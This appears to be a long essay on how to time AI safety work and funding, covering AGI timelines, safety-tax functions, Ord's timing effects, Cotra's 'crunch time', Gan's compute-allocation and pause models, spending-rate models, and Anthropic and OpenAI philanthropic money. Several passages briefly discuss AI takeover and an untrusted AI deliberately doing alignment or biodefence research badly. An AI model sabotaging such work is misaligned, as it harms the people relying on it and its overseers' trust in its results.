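More than half of his early period, which ends in about 2035, has passed, and the probabilities have shifted a long way towards its remaining years. According to *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AI soon, imply a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term and 35% in the next, which ends in January 2033. On those figures, the early scenario is more than twice as likely as the late one. Ord is less sure. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July, he argues that transformative AI is probably a decade away, close to the boundary between the two periods.

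If the two scenarios are now equally likely and nothing else has changed since 2015, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour early work. But hardly anyone worked on AI safety in 2015, whereas funders now spend well over a billion dollars a year on it and related risks. Ord thinks the people already in the field are "hedging strongly against early transformative AI", so the late scenario may be the neglected one in 2026. If they have by now done twice as much work for the early scenario as for the late one, h(L)/h(E) is 0.5, and at even odds the second model favours late work by two to one.

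Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) redoes the comparison for AI research that becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Unlike Cotton-Barratt, it also accounts for how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. One of its two authors estimates that this future would be 29% more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, and the other estimates 54%, largely because they fear that a very fast transition would let a few people seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

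Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage that, since they can start today and few others will have time to. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb money. The field's resources will also be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027 if they keep growing by 10% to 25% a year, as those of the effective altruism community have. So the same facts can give a researcher reason to focus on the early scenario and a funder reason to focus on the middle one. Forethought admits that it might have ranked the value of the three futures differently on another day, and it leaves aside how likely each date is.

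One commenter on *Broad Timelines* still thinks most people should prepare for early AI, partly because such work tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a distant date tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. Ord granted in an interview with Wiblin that work on early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants a balanced portfolio. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on the near future and high-school students on later dates.

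### Choosing a spending schedule

One toy model combines a threshold of unknown size with a deadline of unknown date for a fund that pays for AI safety research. In the model, humanity survives if total research reaches the threshold by the time AGI arrives; otherwise, everyone dies. The fund's managers choose a *spending schedule*, a plan for what share of the capital to spend in each period. Unspent money earns a return, so waiting lets the fund buy more research, provided AGI doesn't come first.

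The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for both the research required and the date of AGI. Both unknowns follow *log-normal* distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If people survive AGI, the benefit of any money left over is the logarithm of the amount. The managers want to maximise the average benefit, and spending everything on safety would leave no money to produce it.

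If the median date for AGI is about 2050, the managers' best schedule is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely within the next decade, increase spending to about 3% of capital a year as the median date approaches, and reduce it afterwards. If the median is 100 years away, they should invest everything for 50 years and then spend about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should start spending immediately, at about 5% a year.

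The direction of this result is more believable than the percentages. In an earlier version of the model, which gave no value to leftover money, the best schedule also spent faster if AGI was closer, but the rates were much higher, and in some cases it spent the entire fund at a certain point. The 5% therefore depends heavily on how much good the managers expect to do with money after AGI. The model also assumes that all donors act as one, that they revise the schedule only once a decade and that they can turn money into research instantly and at any scale. The last assumption makes waiting look better than it is, because a fund that waits until the danger is close may find nobody to hire.

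### When the threshold moves

So far D has been a fixed number, as if alignment were a theorem that somebody has to prove once. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, argues that only some problems are like this. Fire-resistant materials largely solve the problem of burning buildings, even for buildings much bigger than their inventors had in mind. Computer security needs ongoing work, because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mix of these two kinds.

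The *safety tax* is the amount people invest in making a technology safe as a share of what they invest in making it more capable. A *safety tax function* gives the tax required at each level of capability. Cotton-Barratt expects the function to start low, because weak systems can't do much harm, and to end at a steady level once people have discovered everything important about building the technology and making it safe. It usually peaks in between, when systems are already dangerous and people are still investing in research into how to control them.

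In this invented example, the amounts are totals since the technology began:

| Stage | Invested in capability | Required tax | Required safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | $100 billion | 0.1% | $0.1 billion |
| Human-level AI | $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion |
| Early superintelligence | $3 trillion | 10% | $300 billion |
| Mature technology | $30 trillion | 1% | $300 billion |

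A world that always spent 1% as much on safety as on capabilities would have invested enough at three of the four stages. At the third stage, it would have spent $30 billion on safety when $300 billion was required, and it might never reach the fourth. A world that had spent exactly what was required up to human-level AI would need to spend another $290 billion on safety while capability spending rose by $2 trillion. Its safety spending would have to be 14.5% of that increase, after years at 1% or less.

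Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks that whether companies and governments will manage to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and the level at which the tax finally settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% of the spending on capability should be fairly easy to pay, but one that reaches 1,000 times that spending would take extraordinary coordination.

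For AI, he expects the tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, there should be plenty of theory and practice to draw on. In the middle period, AI may have automated capability research but not safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. This is plausible, but it assumes the later systems will be good at the kind of judgement that safety research requires. If they aren't, the tax could stay high well beyond early superintelligence.

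A high tax may also be more affordable than it sounds. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes keeping the most expensive precautions for the riskiest tasks, such as developing new AI models. Making 0.1% of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%. But the saving depends on finding those actions. If 1% of actions need these precautions, the total cost roughly doubles, and if the danger is spread across ordinary tasks, the idea doesn't work.

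Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so the required tax is a set of curves, one for each level of risk that people might accept. For AI, these curves probably lie far apart, so a funder who aims at the peak still doesn't know how large the threshold is. The total investment also doesn't capture when the work can be done. Some safety work may be possible only once AI reaches a certain level, and some may take years however many people join in. Even if $290 billion were available at the peak, the work might not be finished in time.

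## Which work should come early, and which should wait?

A field with enough money and people overall can still fail if it does things in the wrong order. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described five ways the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. One favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early.

### Ord's five effects

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was greater, that regulation mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by working later, when she knew what mattered most.

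*Course setting* means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction, and correcting its course if it isn't. If a field is training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can move between risks, every year of delay produces more people with the wrong training. *Self-improvement* is anything that makes a person or organisation better at its work in a lasting way, such as a degree, better management or political influence. A degree is worth more early in a career because the graduate has more years to use it.

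*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour much faster, and Ord guesses that an early hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours later. Recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

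The last effect is *serial depth*. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Research may be similar if each discovery depends on the one before, in which case hiring more people near the deadline won't make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which wouldn't justify starting decades ahead.

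Ord concludes that a field should first build up flexible resources, such as money, supporters and influence, and do most of its direct work later. People can apply these resources to whatever turns out to matter, so it does less harm if they can't yet foresee what that will be. He thinks it plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction could have ten times as much value. If he is measuring both against the same hour of later research, work on growth could be worth more than 100 times as much as early research. A ratio that large would justify doing almost no early research, but these figures are guesses.

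He doesn't go that far. Some early research may be necessary to find out whether a risk is real or which part of it to study. It can also make a subject respectable enough for other academics to take up, and a movement with only abstract ideas to offer would struggle to raise money or keep its members. But he sees all of these as reasons to do research for the sake of direction or growth.

The advice also depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For the "Top 100" AI researchers among them, the median was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

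A shorter wait for AI strengthens the case for doing direct work sooner. It leaves less time for a movement to grow first: a hypothetical movement growing by 20% a year would be 95 times its original size after 25 years, but only 2.5 times after five. People can also see a danger five years away more clearly than one 25 years away, so they have less reason to put off direct work. In his reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt adds that few people will have done any direct work if AI comes early.

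In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, which had reposted the essay from the Global Priorities Project, recommended it to readers again. The curator asked whether the community had used its resources well over the decade since, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and its own size and cohesion. One commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. Another suggested working with the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said their answer rested largely on the belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

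A few comments can't settle the question, and the answer still depends on when AI arrives. The community probably moved into direct work too early if the critical moment comes in 2045, but if it comes in 2029, some of the research that Ord would have postponed may be the only research available. The field has more money than it did in 2014 but still too few people to give it away, which gives some support to the first complaint.

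### Saving up for AI researchers

Ord thought that early research might be wasted, partly because people might later build tools that made it easier. AI itself could be an extreme example of such a tool. If AI systems will soon do most safety research faster and more cheaply than people can, a funder might do better to keep the money until then.

Ajeya Cotra set out this possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. She is interested in *crunch time*, the short period, before the critical moment, when AI systems can do much of the relevant research. It starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might then take one or two years, or even six months. Cotra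 thinks that, by default, a superintelligence that nobody can control could arrive about 12 months after crunch time starts.

During that time, people would move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting society from it. AIs could study how to align their successors, find and patch security flaws before attackers do, develop defences against engineered diseases, and help governments negotiate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their published safety plans. Cotra would still like the transition to take ten or twenty years instead of one. She thinks the plan also answers what to do during a slowdown.

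Cotra says funders shouldn't ignore AI labour until crunch time. She expects crunch time to matter because many tasks that were hard to automate will become easier. AIs that are good at AI research can help build AIs that are good at other things, such as biodefence or moral philosophy.

#### The case for holding money and chips

Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was paying people's salaries. Within a few years, most of it might go on AI instead, either by paying for access to companies' models or by renting the chips to run them. Open Philanthropy might therefore want billions of dollars ready to spend quickly. She also suggested that it track its spending on AI labour separately and check whether that share is rising as fast as AI's abilities.

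Computing power could become very expensive just when a funder needs it, because companies would want it for training their next models. A funder can guard against this by owning shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, which would probably rise along with the price of computing. It could also buy chips and rent them out until crunch time, though it would then need a deal with an AI company to run the latest models on them.

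Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of a researcher's work costs $250,000, so $10 million buys 40 researcher-years today. If AI could do equally good work at crunch time for a tenth of the price, the same money would buy 400. If demand also made computing four times as expensive, $10 million would buy only 100. Waiting would then be better if the funder had more than a 40% chance of getting access to good enough models in time. If half the money had been invested in shares that also quadrupled, the fund would be worth $25 million and buy 250 researcher-years, so any chance of access above 16% would be enough.

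Cotra guesses that access to the best AI systems will be fairly open at the start of crunch time. The leading companies seemed to be within about a month of each other, and companies with close rivals have to sell their best products. Later, small differences could grow if each company's AI speeds up that company's research, and a company that pulled ahead might keep its best systems to itself. A funder who plans to buy AI labour therefore needs to be ready near the start of crunch time.

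#### What money can't buy at the last minute

The example assumes that a late researcher-year is as useful as an early one, which isn't true for several kinds of work. Stockpiles of protective equipment require factories and warehouses. A treaty requires officials from different countries to meet and agree, and Cotra thinks people need years to become familiar enough with the idea of one to consider it in a crisis. She advises specialising now in whatever AIs will be worst at when the time comes.

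Ord's idea of serial depth also applies to work done by AIs. A hundred AIs can work on a theoretical problem in parallel, but if the solution needs four insights, each building on the last, none of them can start on the second until the first is found. Spending money now to find the first one or two could shorten the wait more than spending the same amount later.

People also need a way to trust the results. An AI with goals of its own would have a motive to do alignment research badly, and Cotra points out that this also applies to biodefence and anything else that would make humans harder to overpower. Checking every result limits how fast the work can go, but people who don't check may be handing over power. Before the work starts, they therefore need methods for getting useful work out of an untrusted system. They also need clear descriptions of the problems, since AIs do best on tasks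 that give quick feedback on success. Many supporters of the 2024 plan had hoped to "wing" this step.

AI may also help capability research more than safety research. Companies work hardest at making models good at coding and AI research, and Cotra expects AI to be less useful the further a task is from those. Much technical safety research looks very similar to other machine-learning work, but policy and philosophy don't, and AI might still be poor at them when capability research is advancing quickly. In the worst case, AIs that are good only at AI research stumble on a design for a far more general system, and crunch time ends before they have helped with safety.

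Even if AI is as good at safety research as at capabilities research, companies have to decide to use it for safety. If the plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that they don't. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very clever people might put only 100 of them on safety. Wiblin notes in a summary of the interview that none of the companies has said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect. A law could require half, but inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to tell which work counted as safety.

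Funders would also have trouble acting quickly. A grant at Open Philanthropy typically started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process too slow for spending a billion dollars in a month. If AI had become excellent at mathematics but was still bad at choosing grants, the staff might not notice from their own work that it was time to spend. They would also fear spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A funder who wants the option of spending quickly needs to prepare now by choosing what would trigger the spending, deciding who can approve it, and regularly testing which grantees' work AI can already do.

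#### What the companies are doing now

Some of the shift to AI labour has already happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of when to pause AI development, is a small example. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked all the results.

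The evidence about redirecting resources is less encouraging. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relies on rough labels, because Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and doesn't normally track it by task. That year, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, but it sets no amount of computing for safety research. By comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

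None of this shows what companies would do in an emergency. But Cotra thinks a large company is unlikely to make such a big change suddenly, and hopes the share for safety will rise steadily as AI improves. Anthropic's share, at 6%, would have to rise a lot.

### Two models of the last eighteen months

Gan's two papers, both dated November 2026, use the same model to ask how a company should time its safety work once AI is speeding up its own development. The period begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model:

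monthly danger = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of the current ability for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in ability. Going slower doesn't change the total danger from the steps, but it gives each model more time to do harm. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger.

Most of the numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project or are Gan's own assumptions. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Half of the company's computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and its total computing doubles every six months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. On that assumption, a month of safety research using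 the usual 5% of computing removes 8.3% of all later danger. Progress speeds up so much that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

#### Should safety's share come early?

In the paper on allocation, a regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while costing customers no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. All these plans take the extra computing for safety from customers, and all except full speed cost them the same amount:

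| Share of computing for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, from over a third down to 5% | 51.0% |

Better timing alone therefore lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Computing is also worth less to customers at the start, when the company has less of it and its models are weaker, so diverting a share to safety then deprives them of less. The early period is longer than it may sound, however, because the third plan cuts safety's share when AI is 30% of the way to the final level of ability, which on Gan's formula happens after about 12 of the 18 months.

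The order could reverse if safety research became more productive fast enough. Safety should rise relative to customers only while:

growth in research productivity > (current danger ÷ danger still ahead) + growth in the value of customers' share

With Gan's numbers, a month of safety research would have to become more than 3.16 times as productive by the end for this to be possible, and even that might not be enough. The basic version of the model leaves out the benefit that someone might hope to gain by waiting for AIs that can do research. It assumes that a month of research yields as much learning at the start as at the end, and that learning depends on safety's *share* of the computing, so 5% of the computing yields no more learning after the total has grown eightfold. If the part of safety research that uses computing produced more as the total grew, one of the reasons for starting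 early would weaken or disappear.

Gan also asks whether the computing should come from capability research instead of customers. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. At the 11.5% budget, the best plans that can also cut capability research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point. With a budget six times as large, they can lower it from 30% to 21%, and they make most of the cuts at the start. Taking computing from capability research also sacrifices less than taking it from customers if capability research uses more than 64% of all computing. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts, though this includes free users and some safety work.

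The results are more informative about the order of work than about the size of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best customer-funded plan lowers that chance to about 14%.

#### Should a pause come early?

The paper on ceilings and deadlines considers a regulator who promises that the danger will never exceed about 4.9% a month and that no advance in ability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing on safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

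One plan that can keep them puts everything into safety for a year and then develops AI on the original schedule, a year late. By then, the company has four times as much computing, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months under this plan.

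Learning first is less attractive if later research is more productive. Researchers may have stronger AI assistants by then, and they can study dangerous behaviour that weaker models don't show. Early knowledge can also lose its value. A method for reading one model's internal workings may fail on a model with a different design, and a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning is little use if the next model doesn't write its reasoning down. In Gan's model, if half of the knowledge survives, research that would have cut the danger to a quarter of its original level cuts it only to half.

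Gan gives an exact condition for choosing between two dates for a pause of the same length. The later date is better if the extra protection it gives afterwards is greater than the protection lost between the two dates plus any extra danger during the pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development has a first stage with 0.2 units of danger and a second with 1. Pausing before the first stage adds 0.01 units, because the existing model is weak, while pausing between the stages adds 0.1. If a pause at either date halves all the danger that follows it, total danger is 0.61 units with the early pause and 0.8 with the late one. If the late pause instead cuts the danger that follows to a quarter, and half of the knowledge gained in the early pause fades before the second stage, total danger is about 0.82 with the early pause and 0.55 with the late one.

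Gan's own comparison uses a 12-month pause in which the computing for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe: pause at once | Chance of catastrophe: pause at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
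| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last case, by about three points. Rising productivity alone isn't enough to make waiting worthwhile, because an early pause protects against much more of the danger. Losing early knowledge makes a much larger difference, roughly doubling the remaining risk no matter when the pause comes.

A limit on monthly danger complicates the choice of when to pause. In the last case, no 12-month pause keeps the danger within a limit of 4.9% a month. With a looser limit of 15% a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge that will still be useful for the final models, and a later one starts after the danger has already passed the limit. Month 13.5 is the best start date within the limit, although a pause in month 9 would result in lower risk over the whole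 period.

Both papers simplify a good deal by assuming that the company obeys the regulator, that its computing grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, and that no rival reacts. They also treat the danger as over once AI surpasses the top experts, which assumes that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. The comparison of pauses leaves out safety research that makes AI more capable.

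The models also begin at roughly the start of crunch time, so they can't show whether a funder should spend in 2026 or save until then. They do suggest that there would be little time to get organised. A foundation that took six months to agree on its first large grant would miss a third of the period, and in most of Gan's cases that third is the most useful.

Gan concludes that the two things most worth measuring are how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. Researchers can start measuring the second now by testing whether a method developed on one model still works on the next. In Ord's terms, this testing is course setting, so it should be done early.

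## How fast should money be spent?

Gan's models start after AI has automated software engineering. A funder in December 2026 still has to decide how much of their money to save until then. Invested money grows, but it comes too late if the critical moment arrives before it is spent, and it buys less if good projects become scarcer or more expensive.

Waiting one more year pays if:

(1 + return) × (chance that the critical moment doesn't come that year) > 1 + rise in the cost of useful work

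Suppose, with invented numbers, that investments return 7% a year, the critical moment has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and costs don't rise. Waiting a year then multiplies what the money can be expected to buy by 1.07 × 0.97 = 1.04, a gain of about 4%. If the chance is 5% and costs rise by 5% a year, the multiplier is 1.07 × 0.95 ÷ 1.05 = 0.97, a loss of about 3%.

The rule leaves out diminishing returns. A funder who makes the best grants first will usually achieve less by spending $10 million in one year than by spending $2 million a year for five years. Funders therefore need to decide what share of their money to spend each year.

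### Patient philanthropy

The case for saving nearly all of the money is called *patient philanthropy*. Interest rates partly reflect people's impatience to have money now. A donor who cares as much about people in 50 years as about people today can profit from that impatience. At 5% a year above inflation, $10 million grows to $115 million in 50 years.

The economist Philip Trammell modelled a donor who earns a constant return on investments, faces diminishing returns to spending and discounts the future only slightly for the risk of catastrophe. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites earlier estimates that the effective altruism community, which tries to give where it does the most good, should spend just over 1% of its capital a year.

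The argument depends heavily on that risk being small. If there is a 1% chance each year that the money becomes useless, the $10 million has an expected value of $69 million after 50 years. If the chance is 10% a year, the expected value is $0.6 million. The cause must also still need money by then, its costs must rise more slowly than the fund, and the donor's successors must stay loyal to the original purpose. These conditions are much more likely to hold for a problem that will last for centuries than for one with a deadline that may be a few years away.

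### A model with a deadline

Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can save money or spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how developers build AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

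With the default inputs, and with spending in millions of dollars, the two stocks change each year roughly like this:

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition − 25% of existing influence

The exponents on spending produce diminishing returns. Doubling one year's research budget yields only 23% more research, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. This strongly favours spreading the money over several years. If we ignore interest and depreciation, $100 million spent in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units of research, while $10 million a year for ten years produces about 20 in total.

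Influence fades much faster than research. Half of it is gone in under three years, because a friendly developer may fall behind or new developers may appear. But it also builds on itself, because people who have earned trust find it easier to earn more. The competition term represents influence getting more expensive as other groups try to sway the same developers. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

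Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. For each year, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success if AGI arrives that year by the probability that it does, then add up the results. Users set these probabilities by fitting a log-normal distribution to their own forecasts. A 2% annual discount accounts for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless.

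The model can also include a *fire alarm*, a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and wants to spend all the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer guess that the alarm would come six months before AGI and that the funder would manage to spend only 10% of the money, because the funder might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell investments in time. Their main results assume no alarm. Adding one improves the expected outcome by 36% and, surprisingly, favours spending faster before the alarm, probably because they assume that earlier research and influence make last-minute spending more productive.

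#### How much to spend each year

The first figure in each cell below is the best share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The second is the gain over spending 4% a year indefinitely, which Cook and Corlouer used as a generous stand-in for what funders were doing:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
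| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 6–8% (gain 6%) | 5–9% (gain 2%) |

"Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4% if AGI had arrived in 2022. Two cases have ranges because the paper gives different figures for them in different places. The gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%.

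From these results, Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, split about evenly between research and influence. They estimated that the actual rate was 3% or less. For Open Philanthropy, they divided its $80 million of AI grants in 2021 by a sixth of its $17.8 billion in capital, which they guessed was the least it would commit to AI.

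The best schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment growth and keeping the capital constant. This result assumes that capital was growing by 20% a year, slowing towards 8.5%, so spending all the growth would have meant spending several times as fast as real funders did. With slower growth, the best spending rate falls but stays above the actual rate at the time.

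A month later, Cook reran the model with nearly all the inputs uncertain and some spending allowed after a fire alarm. The best constant rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These runs used few samples, but they support "at least 5%" much better than 35%, which comes from a single corner of the table. The toy model from the earlier threshold discussion, which also values money left over after AGI, gave about 5% for a median AGI date ten years away.

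#### Objections to the model

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was how poorly it handles safety research funded by others. This hardly matters if others fund very little research, but if they fund a great deal, the funder's own schedule makes little difference. The funder also can't delay AGI in the model, and users have to enter any help from AI with safety research by hand.

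When Cook and Corlouer posted their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had modelled the same problem as a game between funders thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. In particular, the value of spending after a fire alarm depended on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer gave research an exponent of 0.05 after the alarm, instead of 0.3, to represent worse returns. This works if $500 million is written as 500, because 500^0.05 is 1.4 and 500^0.3 is 6.5. If it is written as 0.5 billion, the lower exponent gives the higher value, because 0.5^0.05 is 0.97 and 0.5^0.3 is 0.81. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm and that their figures were in millions anyway. This reply defends the main results, but not the claim that an alarm favours faster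 spending.

Another reader felt that funders would have to lower their standards disastrously to spend so much, so something in the model had to be wrong. The mistake may be its assumption of an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last. Funders might already be paying for everything that does more good than harm, and careless spending could damage the whole movement's reputation. This seems the more serious objection for a funder, because correcting all the equations would not resolve it.

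### What are better forecasts worth?

Since the best spending rate depends so much on when AGI arrives, Cook extended the model to estimate what a funder gains from better forecasts. The extension compares a "short" forecast, with a median of 2027, to a "medium" one based on Metaculus, with a median of 2039. A funder who went from being certain of one forecast to being certain of the other, and changed their spending to match, would improve their expected outcome by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction of the change. These figures are for medium difficulty and rely on the same guessed inputs.

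Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast is worth little. The best schedule barely changes, because someone that unsure is already planning for both short and long timelines. Cook found that people who are almost sure that AGI is near could gain the most from checking their forecast, particularly if they are giving up future growth to spend fast, because they would lose the most by being wrong.

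Forecasts of transformative AI in late 2026 still disagree enough to affect whether money should be saved or spent. Kokotajlo's imply a 28% chance by January 2029, or roughly 15% a year over the two years until then. Ord's 80% range of 3 to 100 years implies about 3.5% a year for the first three years, if the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates. If money is useless for safety once transformative AI arrives, saving breaks even at an annual return of about 18% under Kokotajlo's forecast and 4% under Ord's. Cook and Corlouer use a long-run stock-market return of 8.5%, which would justify saving under Ord's forecast but not under Kokotajlo's.

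Kokotajlo's median is about five years away and Ord's best guess is about ten. Both are short by the standards of the 2022 table, in which even the earliest median was eight years away. The available capital has changed too. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed within weeks of their paper. In the model, halving the initial money cuts the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%.

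### How much money is coming?

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 put a market price on a large amount of promised giving. Canelakes (2026) divides this giving into three channels in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. First, the company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into its Public Benefit Fund. Second, by one estimate, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and the company's matching programme would add about $53 billion. The third, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, is the largest and the least certain. It isn't legally binding, and the co-founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

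All of this depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

The other big pool of money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it made about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. Giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) says the Foundation has approved $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is still less than 1% of its holdings a year. The Foundation has committed $25 billion in total but set no deadline.

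| Source | Promised or held | When people can spend it | Is it for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Undecided |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | In stages, mostly from spring 2027 | Each donor chooses |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet | Mainly for other causes |
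| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Now, but slowly | In part |

Some Anthropic staff can already sell shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees, directors and others apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Holders may sell another 300 to 350 million on each of four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more after the annual results. Heavy selling could push down the share price and reduce the value of every pledge. Donations may also take time to reach a working charity, because many donors use *donor-advised funds*, accounts that hold donated money until the donor recommends a grant. These funds have no annual payout requirement.

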